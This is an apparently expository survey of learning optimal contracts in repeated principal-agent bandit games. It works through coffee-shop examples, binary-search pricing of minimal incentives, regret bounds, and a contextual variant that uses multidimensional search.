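# Learning Optimal Contracts When the Principal Can Act Only Through a Self-Interested Agent

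## The repeated game and how the principal's loss is measured

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants something done that only another party, the agent, can do, and the agent has his own interests. An employer and a worker are one example. Economists who study these problems, in the field called contract theory, have mostly asked what the principal should pay when she already knows what the agent wants, or at least how likely each possible set of preferences is. Newer research uses tools from machine learning to study a principal who does not know what the available actions are worth to her or to the agent. She learns by making an offer, watching the response and adjusting the next offer, over a fixed number of rounds T, called the horizon.

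Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, motivate the game with an online shop. The owner wants a customer to buy the products that earn her the most, while the customer buys what he likes best. She cannot choose for him, but she can attach a coupon to a product. Afterwards she knows what he bought and what she made on the sale, but not how much he liked it or how close he came to buying something else. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, give an example with higher stakes, in which a government pays landowners to leave their forest standing. It can see whether the forest is still there, but not what each owner would have earned by clearing it.

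In the version that Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, study, a round runs as follows.

1. The principal names one action and promises a payment if the agent takes it.
2. The agent adds the promised payment to his own reward from that action, compares the total with his rewards from the other actions, and takes whichever is largest.
3. The principal sees which action he took and collects her own reward, which varies by chance from round to round. She pays him if he took the named action.
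4. The agent collects his own reward, which she never sees.

The agent is greedy, or myopic, meaning that he maximises his payoff in the current round without considering how his choice will affect later offers. Dogan and colleagues let the principal attach a payment to every action at once. Scheid and colleagues point out that a single payment is enough, since she wants only one action taken in a given round.

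### Bandits, and what changes when someone else pulls the arm

Without the agent, the problem is a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of learning by trial and error. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one of K arms and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. He doesn't see what the other arms would have given.

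The learner has to explore, which means pulling arms that look worse in case they are better, and exploit, which means pulling the arm that looks best so far. He can do only one of these in each round. Pure exploitation fails because an unlucky first pull can make the best arm look poor, and a learner who never pulls it again won't find out that it is the best. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) introduces deliberate exploration for this reason.

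A principal who could choose the actions herself would face exactly this problem. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) make this observation about a related game without payments in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*. When someone else chooses the actions, she must get each experiment from a person who gains nothing by it. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, describe the conflict for platforms that recommend actions to a stream of users, where exploring is worthwhile for a principal who stays for the whole run but not for users who care only about their own visit.

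Besides her own average reward from each action, the principal must learn the smallest payment that will get the agent to take it. She has less evidence about this because she sees her own rewards as numbers but can infer his preferences only from his choices. If she offers 0.3 for an action and he takes it, the payment needed was at most 0.3; if he declines, it was at least 0.3. A binary search, which halves the range of possible payments with each offer, makes good use of such answers. Dogan and colleagues note that if all his rewards rose by the same amount, he would make the same choices in response to every possible offer, so she can learn the differences between his rewards but never their level. She needs only the differences to set the payment.

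A principal might instead try to steer the agent with information. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) simulates an example in which a professor recommends some weak students along with the strong ones so that a recruiter will hire both. This works only while the professor knows something the recruiter does not. A payment changes what an action is worth to the agent without changing his beliefs, so it works even on an agent who already knows everything about his own rewards.

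### The minimal incentive and the joint surplus

The agent's own reward from action a is s_a, and the principal's average reward from it is θ_a (theta). Scheid and colleagues assume that each s_a lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same throughout.

Left alone, the agent takes his favourite action and gets max_b s_b, the largest of his rewards. To draw him to action a instead, the principal must make up the difference between his favourite and a. That difference is the minimal incentive:

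π*_a = max_b s_b − s_a

The threshold payment is zero for the agent's favourite action. At exactly the threshold, the agent is indifferent, so in practice the principal adds a little to make him prefer the action she wants. In one of Dogan and colleagues' numerical examples, the threshold is 2 and the principal offers 2.1.

Her best payoff follows in two steps. Any payment that moves him to action a is at least π*_a, so the most she can keep from that action is

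θ_a − π*_a = θ_a + s_a − max_b s_b

The last term is the same whichever action she aims for. The best she can do in a round, even with full knowledge, is therefore

V = max_a (θ_a + s_a) − max_b s_b

The joint surplus of action a is θ_a + s_a, the principal's expected reward plus the agent's. The principal should steer the agent towards the action with the largest joint surplus, which may be neither her favorite nor his. This is in her own interest because she has to compensate him for whatever he gives up by taking that action.

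Suppose the shop sells a famous coffee and its own brand. The customer values the famous coffee at 0.9 and the shop's brand at 0.5. The owner earns 0.2 on the famous coffee and 0.8 on the shop's brand.

| | Famous brand | Own brand |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's reward s_a | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Owner's reward θ_a | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Joint surplus | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Minimal incentive | 0 | 0.4 |
| Owner's payoff after paying | 0.2 | 0.4 |

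She should offer a coupon worth slightly more than 0.4 on the own-brand coffee, which leaves her with about 0.4 instead of 0.2. If her earnings on the own brand fall to 0.5, they are still more than twice what she earns on the famous coffee, but the joint surplus is now 1.0 for the own brand and 1.1 for the famous coffee. She would keep only about 0.1 after the coupon, so she does better to let him buy the famous coffee, which earns her 0.2.

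In both cases the customer ends up with 0.9, the same as if she had offered him nothing. A fully informed principal keeps all of the gain from steering, which makes her a demanding standard for a learner. It also gives the agent a motive to hide his preferences, since a principal who misjudges them may pay him more. A greedy agent does not act on that motive, but a far-sighted one may.

The same arithmetic works for any number of actions. Scheid and colleagues test their algorithm on five, with these average rewards:

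| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reward s_a | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Principal's reward θ_a | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Principal's payoff after the minimal incentive | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.31 | 0.25 |

Without payment, the agent takes action 2, his favourite, and the principal gets 0.24. If she pays him 0.26, he takes action 3 instead and she keeps 0.62. Action 5 is worth 0.65 to her before payment, but it is the agent's least favourite, and paying him to take it would leave her with barely more than 0.24.

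### When she cannot see the action

All of this assumes that the principal sees what the agent does but does not know his preferences. Economists call this adverse selection, as distinct from moral hazard, where the agent's actions are hidden. In an example from Dogan and colleagues, an employer faces adverse selection when she does not know how productive a worker is, and moral hazard when she cannot see how hard he works.

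When the action is hidden, the principal sees only a random outcome whose probabilities depend on the action, so she has to tie her payment to the outcome. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, compare the joint surplus to a pie. The contract affects its size, by influencing which action the agent takes, and how the two of them divide it. With hidden effort, the principal may no longer be able to keep the whole gain. In their running example, the agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a large effort at a cost of 2, and the principal's expected rewards are 0, 4 and 6. If she could see his effort, she would pay 2 for the large one and keep 4, as the formula for V predicts. When she cannot see it, her best contract costs 2.5 on average and leaves her 3.5, because a good outcome can also follow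 a moderate effort.

### Regret

Regret measures what her ignorance costs her. It is the gap between what a fully informed principal would have earned over T rounds and what the learner can expect to earn:

R(T) = T·V − E[sum over all rounds of (her reward − her payment)]

where E stands for the average over chance. The coffee example, where V is 0.4, shows how the loss builds up. If the owner offers a coupon of 0.41 when 0.4 would do, she loses 0.01. If she offers 0.39, the customer buys the famous brand, she earns 0.2, and she has lost 0.2. Overpaying costs her in proportion to the error, while underpaying by any amount at all costs her the sale. Both Dogan and colleagues and Scheid and colleagues have their principals add a safety margin to the estimated price for this reason.

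The benchmark varies between papers, and a regret figure means little without it. Liu and Ratliff study an agent who is still learning his own tastes, and they compare the principal's choices with the best offer she could have made in each round given what he believed at the time. Dütting and colleagues, in their account of learning under hidden actions, use the best single contract of a given kind. If that kind is the linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the reward, the benchmark can be low. In their running example, the best linear contract earns the principal 3 and the best contract of any form earns her 3.5, so she can have very little regret against the linear benchmark and still earn well below what was possible.

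Researchers mostly report how fast regret grows with the horizon. The table uses each rate as reported, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and any constant factor set to 1.

| Regret grows like | Total at T = 10,000 | Average per round | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 0.046 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| T^(11/12) | 4,642 | 0.46 | 316,228 | 0.32 |
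| T (linear) | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With √T regret over 10,000 rounds, the principal loses about as much as if she had played perfectly but forfeited 100 full rewards. With T^(2/3) regret, the figure is 464. In both cases her average loss per round shrinks towards zero as she plays more rounds, which is the sense in which she learns. Under linear regret the average does not shrink. For instance, a principal who never offers a payment in the five-action example loses 0.38 in every round, or 3,800 over 10,000 rounds, and playing longer would not reduce her average loss. Regret of order T^(11/12), a bound that Liu and Ratliff cite from earlier work, still counts as learning, but it is slow, as the table shows.

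The two lower rates are common, and the ordinary bandit shows where they come from. A simple learner pulls each arm N times, then commits to the one with the best average. This exploration adds regret on the order of N. After N pulls his estimates are still off by roughly 1/√N, and he may lose that much in each remaining round, which adds about T/√N. The two terms balance when N is about T^(2/3), and the total regret is then of the same order. At T = 10,000 that means 464 pulls per arm and an error of about 0.046, which over 10,000 rounds also adds up to about 464. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contains the full derivation and an analysis of a better method, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB). UCB adds to each arm's average a bonus that shrinks as the learner gathers data on that arm, and pulls the arm with the highest total. It stops pulling a bad arm as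 soon as the evidence against it is good enough, and its regret is of order √(KT) apart from logarithmic factors.

Õ(√T) is an upper bound, meaning that regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ω(√T) is a lower bound, and Θ(√T) means that both bounds hold. Logarithmic factors can matter at realistic horizons. Dogan and colleagues prove a bound of order √(T log T), which at T = 10,000 is about 303 rather than 100, before any constants are included.

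The lower bound for bandits also applies to the game with an agent. Even if the principal knew every minimal incentive in advance, she would not know her own average rewards. To find the best action, she would have to solve an ordinary bandit problem in which arm a has mean reward θ_a − π*_a. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT) on every such problem, so Liu and Ratliff conclude that no principal can guarantee it here either. She would face that much regret even if she could pull the arms herself, so the agent's presence makes learning harder, in this sense, only to the extent that it raises her regret above √(KT).

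## An agent who knows his own rewards and acts in the open

How far the principal's regret rises above √(KT) depends on how quickly she can learn what to pay the agent. The easiest agent to learn about has fixed rewards, knows them exactly, and takes his best option in full view of her every round. Dogan and colleagues set up the game with such an agent in April 2023. A year later, Scheid and colleagues showed that the principal can learn his preferences so quickly that she does almost as well as if she had known them from the start.

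The assumption that the agent is greedy is easiest to justify when each round brings a new person with the same preferences, because someone who meets the principal only once has no later offers to influence. Scheid and colleagues point out that many applications are like this.

### Learning from random offers

In Dogan and colleagues' game, the principal posts a payment on every action and pays only for the one the agent takes. If he takes action i, his own reward from i plus the payment on i must be at least as large as the same total for any other action a. Rearranging gives

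s_i − s_a ≥ π_a − π_i

where π_a is the payment posted on action a. Each choice yields one such inequality for every action he passed over. Take the five-action example from the previous section, where his rewards are 0.64, 0.99, 0.73, 0.61 and 0.59, and suppose she posts payments of 0.2, 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. His totals are 0.84, 0.99, 1.23, 0.71 and 0.89, so he takes action 3. She can't see the totals, but she now knows that action 3 is worth at most 0.5 less to him than action 2, and at most 0.2 less than action 5.

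Her estimate is any list of rewards that satisfies every inequality collected so far. She can find one by linear programming, without assuming anything about how his rewards are distributed. Because the inequalities involve only differences between rewards, Dogan and colleagues set the reward of action 1 to zero and measure the others relative to it.

The principal can rule out a wrong list of rewards when the agent makes a choice that contradicts it. A nearly correct list is seldom contradicted, because most offers would lead to the same choice under its rewards as under the true ones. Dogan and colleagues have the principal draw payments uniformly at random from a range wide enough to overturn any of the agent's preferences. They prove that a list that is off by β on some action is contradicted in such a round with probability at least αβ², where α is a positive constant. After η random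 rounds, the remaining lists are very likely to be within about √(log η / (αη)) of the true rewards.

The policy built on this estimator is ε-greedy: the principal explores at random with a small probability ε and otherwise acts on her current estimates. She first pays the maximum for each action once, to see one reward from each. Then, in round t, she posts random payments with probability m/t (or with certainty while t is below m), where m is a number she chooses in advance. In the other rounds, she estimates the minimal incentive for each action, adds a margin, and makes the offer with the highest estimated reward for her after payment. The margin is twice the likely error in her estimates, so the agent very probably takes the action she wants.

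Dogan and colleagues give a regret bound for this policy whose leading term is (8/√α)·√(T log T), where the constant α can be extremely small. Random payments settle the comparison between two actions only if the payments on all the others are low enough that the agent won't choose them. The proof's lower bound on the probability of this falls by more than half with each added action. With 30 actions, it contributes a factor of less than one in 200 million to α. Liu and Ratliff's comparison of published results lists the regret bound as max{K, √(log T)}·√T, which leaves out the dependence of α on the number of actions. Scheid and colleagues describe the regret bound as exponential in the number of actions, which better indicates its size.

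The stated regret rate is also hard to reconcile with the policy's exploration schedule as written. The margin shrinks only as random rounds accumulate, and if round t is random with probability m/t, the number of random rounds grows logarithmically. Suppose m = 500 and α = 1, the values Scheid and colleagues later used in a simulation. By round 10,000, the principal has made about 2,000 random offers and still adds about 0.12 to each of her other payments. By round 1,000,000, she has made about 4,300 and adds about 0.09. For total regret to grow like √(T log T), her average loss per round would have to fall about eightfold between those two horizons, but the margin falls by little more than a quarter.

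In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Unobserved Agent Rewards and Perfect-Knowledge Agents*, an early version of the same paper, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) charged the principal for every payment she posted, including those for actions the agent did not take. This makes the random rounds more expensive but makes little difference in the other rounds, where she posts a single payment and he usually accepts it.

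The later version includes a simulation of a health provider who pays patients to keep taking statins. Each patient chooses among four levels of adherence every week for 2,100 weeks, or about 40 years. Raising m from 13 weeks to 19 cut the provider's regret by about 71%, but raising it further to 26 made the results somewhat worse. The right value depends on how far apart the rewards are, as Scheid and colleagues note, and the principal does not know this at the start. The simulation also illustrates steering by joint surplus. For patients who found the treatment very burdensome, full adherence was not the provider's best target, because the payments needed to sustain it would have exceeded her savings.

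### One price at a time

Scheid and colleagues replace the random payments with a sequence of questions about one action at a time. Their method, the Incentivized Principal-Agent Algorithm (IPA), works as follows when the principal knows the horizon T.

1. For each action in turn, she starts from the fact that its minimal incentive lies between 0 and 1. She offers the midpoint of that range on the action and nothing on the others. If the agent takes the action, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. If he takes something else, it becomes the new lower limit. She does this log₂ T times, rounded up, which leaves a range no wider than 1/T.
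2. She sets her price for the action at the upper limit plus 1/T. The extra amount prevents a tie, which he might break in favour of another action.
3. For the rest of the game she runs any standard bandit algorithm. When the algorithm selects an action, she offers the price she has found for it, and he takes it. She then feeds the algorithm her reward minus the price, as though that were the reward from an ordinary arm.

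In the five-action example, the agent's highest reward is 0.99, from action 2. The minimal incentive for each other action is 0.99 minus his reward for that action.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reward s_a | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Minimal incentive | 0.35 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Principal's reward θ_a | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Joint surplus | 0.94 | 1.23 | 1.61 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
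| Gap below the best joint surplus | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The search for the price of action 3 starts from the fact that the agent takes this action whenever his reward from it plus the offer exceeds 0.99.

| Offer number | Range before the offer | Offer | Agent's total from action 3 | He takes | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.23 | action 3 | 0.38 |
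| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.98 | action 2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.105 | action 3 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | 1.043 | action 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.2813 | 1.011 | action 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.25 to 0.2813 | 0.2656 | 0.996 | action 3 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.25 to 0.2656 | 0.2578 | 0.988 | action 2 | 0.24 |

With T = 10,000, she makes 14 offers for each action. After the fourteenth, she knows that the minimal incentive for action 3 lies between 0.25995 and 0.26001, and she sets the price at 0.26011. If she paid that price in all 9,930 rounds left after the five searches, she would overpay by about 1.1 in total.

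### Why the search costs so little

The search is fast because the agent knows his rewards exactly, so every answer is correct and halves the remaining range. Fourteen offers are enough to find a minimal incentive to within 1/10,000. The principal's rewards vary by chance, and the error in an average of N of them shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. If her rewards have a standard deviation of 1, she would need around 100 million rounds to measure her average reward from one action that precisely.

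She needs a price this precise because she repeats any error in every later round. An overpayment of at most 2/T costs her at most 2 over the whole game, however long it lasts. If she stopped after five offers, she would save nine rounds per action, but the price might be 0.03 too high, which adds up to about 300 over 10,000 rounds.

In Theorem 1, Scheid and colleagues add up the costs. With the length of the search written out, the bound is

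R(T) ≤ 2 + (1 + max θ − min θ) · K⌈log₂ T⌉ + R_Alg

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The 2 covers the overpayment. The middle term is the number of search rounds multiplied by the most she can lose in any one of them. R_Alg is the regret of the bandit algorithm over the remaining rounds, with her payments already deducted from its rewards.

In the example there are 5 × 14 = 70 search rounds, and the principal can lose at most 1.81 in each, so the middle term is about 127. Her expected loss, calculated offer by offer, is only about 32. Action 4 accounts for a third of this, because whenever the agent takes it, she receives 0.07 and pays at least 0.38. She loses only 2.3 in the search for action 3, since an accepted offer close to the minimal incentive is almost exactly what she wants.

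A seller looking for the highest price a customer will pay has a similar problem, and can do better than binary search. According to *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), binary search finds the price in the fewest offers but can lose on the order of log T, because the customer may refuse many of them. A more cautious search makes more offers but draws fewer refusals, and loses only on the order of log log T. The principal can't simply copy it, because she may also lose a lot when an offer is accepted. Every time the agent takes action 4, she loses at least 0.93 compared with the best action, so she has reason to make as few offers on it as possible. A search with smaller losses wouldn't improve her overall rate either, since at long horizons she loses more in the bandit phase than in the search.

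When there are very many actions, the search can take up most of the rounds. With 700 actions and T = 10,000, it would take 9,800. If the available actions change from round to round, the principal may not be able to search them one by one, and Scheid and colleagues use a different kind of search for that case.

### Learning her own rewards

After the search, the agent takes whatever action the principal pays him to take, so the principal faces an ordinary bandit problem. IPA discards the rewards she saw during the search and starts the bandit algorithm afresh. Scheid and colleagues show that when that algorithm is UCB, the regret is at most of order √(KT log T) for any set of rewards. When the actions are far enough apart, the bound grows only like log T.

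The second bound depends on each action's gap Δ_a, the amount by which its joint surplus falls short of the best. In the paper's version of UCB, the bonus for an action tried N times is 2√(log T / N). The algorithm largely stops choosing an action once the bonus is smaller than the gap, which takes about 4 log T / Δ_a² tries. Each try loses Δ_a, so the total loss from the action is about 4 log T / Δ_a. For action 5, with a gap of 0.37, this means about 270 tries and a loss of about 100 at T = 10,000. Across the four inferior actions, the principal loses about 290 while learning her own rewards, roughly nine times what she loses in the search to learn the agent's.

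If a gap Δ_a is very small, 4 log T / Δ_a becomes huge, even though choosing that action does little harm. An action that is worse by 0.01 can add at most 100 to her regret over 10,000 rounds. The √(KT log T) bound does not depend on the gaps, so it covers such cases.

The guarantee is weak at short horizons. With all its constants included, it limits the principal's regret in the five-action example to about 3,400 at T = 10,000, not much less than the 3,800 she would lose by never paying the agent. At T = 1,000,000, the limit is about 5,100, while she would lose 380,000 by never paying.

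Scheid and colleagues simulated the same example for 10,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, with noise of variance 1 in the principal's rewards. They compared IPA with the ε-greedy policy and with an oracle, a UCB learner that is given every minimal incentive from the start. IPA's regret was nearly the same as the oracle's, and the ε-greedy policy did worse than both. They chose m = 500 for the ε-greedy policy after trying 12 values from 30 to 10,000. With smaller values, the policy explored too little and had linear regret on some runs, and with larger values it explored too much. The pattern was the same over 100,000 and 1,000,000 rounds.

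This is one set of rewards, and a fairly easy one, since the best action leads by 0.37. Smaller gaps would probably bring IPA even closer to the oracle in relative terms, because both would lose more in the bandit phase while the search would still take 70 rounds.

### How much better anyone could do

No method can improve much on IPA's rate. Even a principal who knew every minimal incentive would face an ordinary bandit problem, where worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT). IPA with UCB matches this bound up to a factor of √(log T).

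Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret for each particular set of rewards. It covers only methods whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the rewards are. This condition excludes lucky guesses such as offering 0.27 on action 3 in every round, which does almost perfectly in the five-action example but would do badly with most other rewards. For the methods covered, regret must grow at least in proportion to log T, and the multiplier depends on how hard it is to tell each inferior action from the best one.

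When the rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, as in the simulation, each inferior action contributes 2/Δ_a to the multiplier. In the example these add up to about 16, which gives a regret of about 146 at T = 10,000. The theorem applies to very long games, so at this horizon 146 shows the rough scale of the unavoidable loss, not a strict minimum. IPA's bound also grows like log T, but with larger constants.

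### What his choices leave unknown

An offer on a single action gets a yes-or-no answer. Fourteen such answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities, so the principal cannot always find a price to within 1/T in many fewer than log₂ T rounds using only such offers. When the agent first refuses, he takes his favourite action instead, so the principal learns which one it is, but later refusals only confirm this.

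The principal can learn only the differences between the agent's rewards, not their level, however many offers she makes. In the example, she can find out that he gives up 0.26 by taking action 3 instead of his favourite, but not whether his favourite is worth 0.99 or 0.40 to him. For the same reason, she can learn that action 3 has a joint surplus 0.37 higher than action 5, but not that its joint surplus is 1.61.

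The principal would need the levels of the agent's rewards only to say how well off he is. If he could also leave the game, leaving would be one more action, and she could measure his other rewards against the reward for leaving.

The search also relies on every answer being correct, because the principal never returns to a part of the range she has ruled out. If the agent refused the first offer of 0.5 on action 3 but answered correctly from then on, her price would end up just above 0.5, and she would pay him nearly twice the minimal incentive for the rest of the game. A greedy agent who knows his own rewards would never refuse that offer, but an agent still learning them might refuse it by mistake, and a far-sighted agent might refuse it on purpose.

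## When the available actions change from round to round

IPA needs about log₂ T offers to find the price of a single action. During those offers, the action has to stay available and the agent's alternatives have to stay the same. A shop whose stock changes daily meets neither condition. For such cases, Scheid and colleagues propose a second algorithm, Contextual IPA, in which the principal learns how much the agent values each feature of an action instead of learning a separate price for every action.

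An action is now a vector of d numbers describing its features. The agent's reward from action a is s·a, the sum of the action's features multiplied by his fixed weights s. The principal's average reward is θ·a, where θ is now her own vector of weights. The agent knows s, but the principal knows neither s nor θ. At the start of round t, both see A_t, the set of available actions, which may share no actions with the previous round's set. The action vectors, s and θ all have length at most 1, so every average reward lies between −1 and 1.

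Suppose the shop describes each coffee by how famous the brand is and how much of the work the shop does itself. The customer gives these features weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and the owner gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.7.

| | Famous brand | Joint label | Own brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Customer's reward | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Owner's reward | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
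| Minimal incentive when all three are on sale | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Minimal incentive when the famous brand has sold out | – | 0 | 0.12 |

The minimal incentive for action a is now

π*(t, a) = max over b in A_t of (s·b) − s·a

and it changes with the set on offer. The customer's tastes are the same on both days, but the price of steering him to the own brand falls from 0.21 to 0.12 when the famous brand sells out, because he has less to give up. A price that the owner found on Monday may therefore be wrong on Tuesday. If she knew his two weights, she could price any coffee on any day, including one she had never sold. The benchmark for her regret changes in the same way: it is the best payoff available in each round, which is 0.44 on the first day and 0.53 on the second.

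### Paying for two actions at once

The agent's response to a payment on one action is hard to interpret here. Suppose all three coffees are on sale and the owner offers the customer 0.25 to buy the own brand. He accepts, since his value for the own brand plus the payment, 0.33 + 0.25, is more than the 0.54 his favourite is worth to him. The owner learns that 0.25 was enough to make him give up his favourite, but not which coffee that was. She also learns that he values the own brand at most 0.25 less than each of the others. But she could not choose in advance which two coffees to compare, which an efficient search requires.

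Scheid and colleagues solve this by having the principal offer payments on only two actions, a₁ and a₂. She offers 3 on a₁ and 3 plus a test amount x on a₂. No two of the agent's rewards differ by more than 2, so the payment of 3 makes a₁ better for him than any unpaid action. He therefore takes a₁ if s·a₁ − s·a₂ is greater than x, and a₂ if it is smaller.

She sets x to her current estimate of the difference. If she believes the customer values the famous brand 0.30 more than the own brand, she offers 3 on the famous brand and 3.30 on the own brand. His totals are 3.54 and 3.63, so he takes the own brand, and she learns that the difference, which is actually 0.21, is at most 0.30. The test is expensive because she pays 3.30 for a sale that earns her 0.65. Any base payment above 2 would work, and she could lower it further as she learned more about his weights. But she makes so few tests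 that lower payments would not change how fast her regret grows.

Each possible pair of weights is a point in the plane. At first, the principal knows only that the agent's point lies within a circle of radius 1. Each test draws a straight line across the remaining region, and the agent's choice shows which side his point is on. With d features, the region is d-dimensional and the line becomes a flat surface.

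### Why halving the region is not enough

*Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016) studies this kind of search in general. In one example, a doctor chooses a dose for each new patient and learns only whether it was too high or too low. A natural rule is to make every cut through the centroid, the average of all the points in the region. By a theorem of Grünbaum, each side then contains at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume, so every answer removes at least that much.

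The three coffees show why a smaller volume may not help. Each coffee's features add up to 1, so comparing the coffees reveals only the difference between the customer's two weights. After enough tests, the region is a long thin strip. The owner knows the difference almost exactly, but the weights could be 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.4 and 0.1. More tests on the same coffees would keep halving the strip's area without shortening it. She can still price these three correctly, but suppose the shop then stocks a plain coffee with features 0.2 and 0.2. When the famous brand is on sale, the plain coffee's minimal incentive is 0.36 if the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, but 0.24 if they are 0.4 and 0.1.

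Therefore, unlike in IPA, the principal can't finish her search before she starts to learn her own rewards. Each round of Contextual IPA goes as follows.

1. For every pair of actions on offer, she works out the width of the region in the direction of that comparison, meaning how far apart two points in it can still be.
2. If any width is 1/T or more, she tests the pair with the largest width, cuts the region according to the agent's answer, and ends the round.
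3. If every width is below 1/T, she uses the centroid as her estimate of the agent's weights and calculates the minimal incentives from it, adding 2/T to each. A bandit algorithm recommends an action, and she offers its price.

The extra 2/T covers the largest error that could remain in the principal's estimates, so the agent always takes the recommended action in step 3, and the principal overpays by at most 4/T.

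This procedure avoids tests in directions where the region is already narrow, but the region's shape can still slow the principal down. Suppose the region is a long thin triangle. Its centroid lies a third of the way from the base to the tip. If she cuts across the triangle there and the agent's point is on the pointed side, she removes 56% of the area but only a third of the length. Reducing the length from 1 to 1/10,000 could take 23 such cuts, compared with 14 if each cut halved the length. In the ten-dimensional version, with one long direction and nine short ones, a cut can remove 61% of the volume but only an eleventh of the length, and the search could take 97 cuts. Lobel and colleagues use shapes of this kind to prove that cutting through the centroid can require on the order of d² log T tests when the target width is 1/T.

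The projected-volume method of Lobel and colleagues reduces this to order d log(dT). The principal keeps a list of perpendicular directions in which the region is already very narrow. To place the next cut, she replaces the region with a simpler one that is a box in the narrow directions and keeps the original outline in the others, a step called cylindrification. The thin triangle becomes a thin rectangle. Its centroid is halfway along, so a cut through it halves the length whichever way the agent answers.

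To bound the number of tests, Lobel and colleagues track the volume of the region's projection onto the directions in which it is still wide. Each test removes at least 1/e², or about 13.5%, of this volume. When the region becomes narrow in a direction, they drop that direction from the projection, which may increase the volume. This happens at most d times, and each increase is limited. The volume also cannot fall below a certain level while any direction is still wide, so the number of tests is limited.

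### Payment errors as corrupted data

In IPA, the principal's overpayment on each action stays the same throughout the bandit phase, so the bandit algorithm faces fixed average rewards. In Contextual IPA, the overpayment varies with the set of available actions and with the current estimate, which depends on the principal's earlier choices. Standard guarantees for bandit algorithms do not cover errors that vary in this way.

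Scheid and colleagues treat the errors as if an adversary had tampered with the principal's data. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem, which also arises when fraudulent clicks distort the data on an advertisement. Its algorithm, CW-OFUL, estimates the weights by regression and, like UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty when it compares actions. The regression gives less influence to observations from directions with little data, where one altered reward could distort the estimate most. If the alterations total at most C, regret is of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors.

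Here C is at most 4, because there are at most T rounds and the error in each is at most 4/T. C is so small that a less robust method would achieve the same rate. For example, one earlier algorithm that He and colleagues list has a corruption term of order dC√T, which is still of order d√T when C = 4.

Scheid and colleagues' proof has a gap at this point. CW-OFUL requires rewards that are linear in the action vector, apart from noise and corruption. The principal's reward after payment is not linear in this way, because the payment also depends on the agent's favourite among the actions on offer. In the coffee example, the owner keeps 0.44 from the own brand on one day and 0.53 on the other, and this difference of 0.09 is much larger than 4/T when the horizon T is long. The gap is easy to close because the principal knows what she paid. She can learn θ from her rewards before payment, which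 are linear, and subtract the price only when she compares actions. Her regret then grows at the same rate, and she does not need a corruption-robust algorithm.

Like most work on corrupted linear bandits, the analysis also assumes that extreme rewards are rare. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) credits He and colleagues with the optimal rate under that assumption and describes results that do not rely on it as relatively limited.

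### The regret bound

Scheid and colleagues prove that the principal needs at most 192·d·log(dT) search rounds. She can lose at most 7 in each, made up of a payment of up to 5 and a difference of up to 2 between her own rewards. With CW-OFUL in the other rounds, the total is

R(T) ≤ 11 + 1344·d·log(dT) + c·d√T·log T

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. (The pseudocode in their appendix has a base payment of 5 instead of 3, which would raise 1344 to 1728.) For long games the last term is the largest. As with fixed actions, the lower bound for the ordinary bandit problem carries over. Here it is of order d√T, so the rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The number of actions does not appear in the bound, so a shop with 10,000 products and five features has the same guarantee as a shop with ten products and five features.

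At moderate horizons the bound is weak. With five features and T = 10,000, it allows about 10,400 search rounds, more than the whole game. Much of this is due to loose rounding, and the same argument with exact arithmetic gives about 3,000. At T = 1,000,000 the stated bound is about 14,800 search rounds, or 1.5% of the game. Some searching is unavoidable, though. If the available actions only let her compare one feature at a time, she must run d separate binary searches, and Lobel and colleagues use this case to prove a lower bound of order d log(T/√d) on the number of tests.

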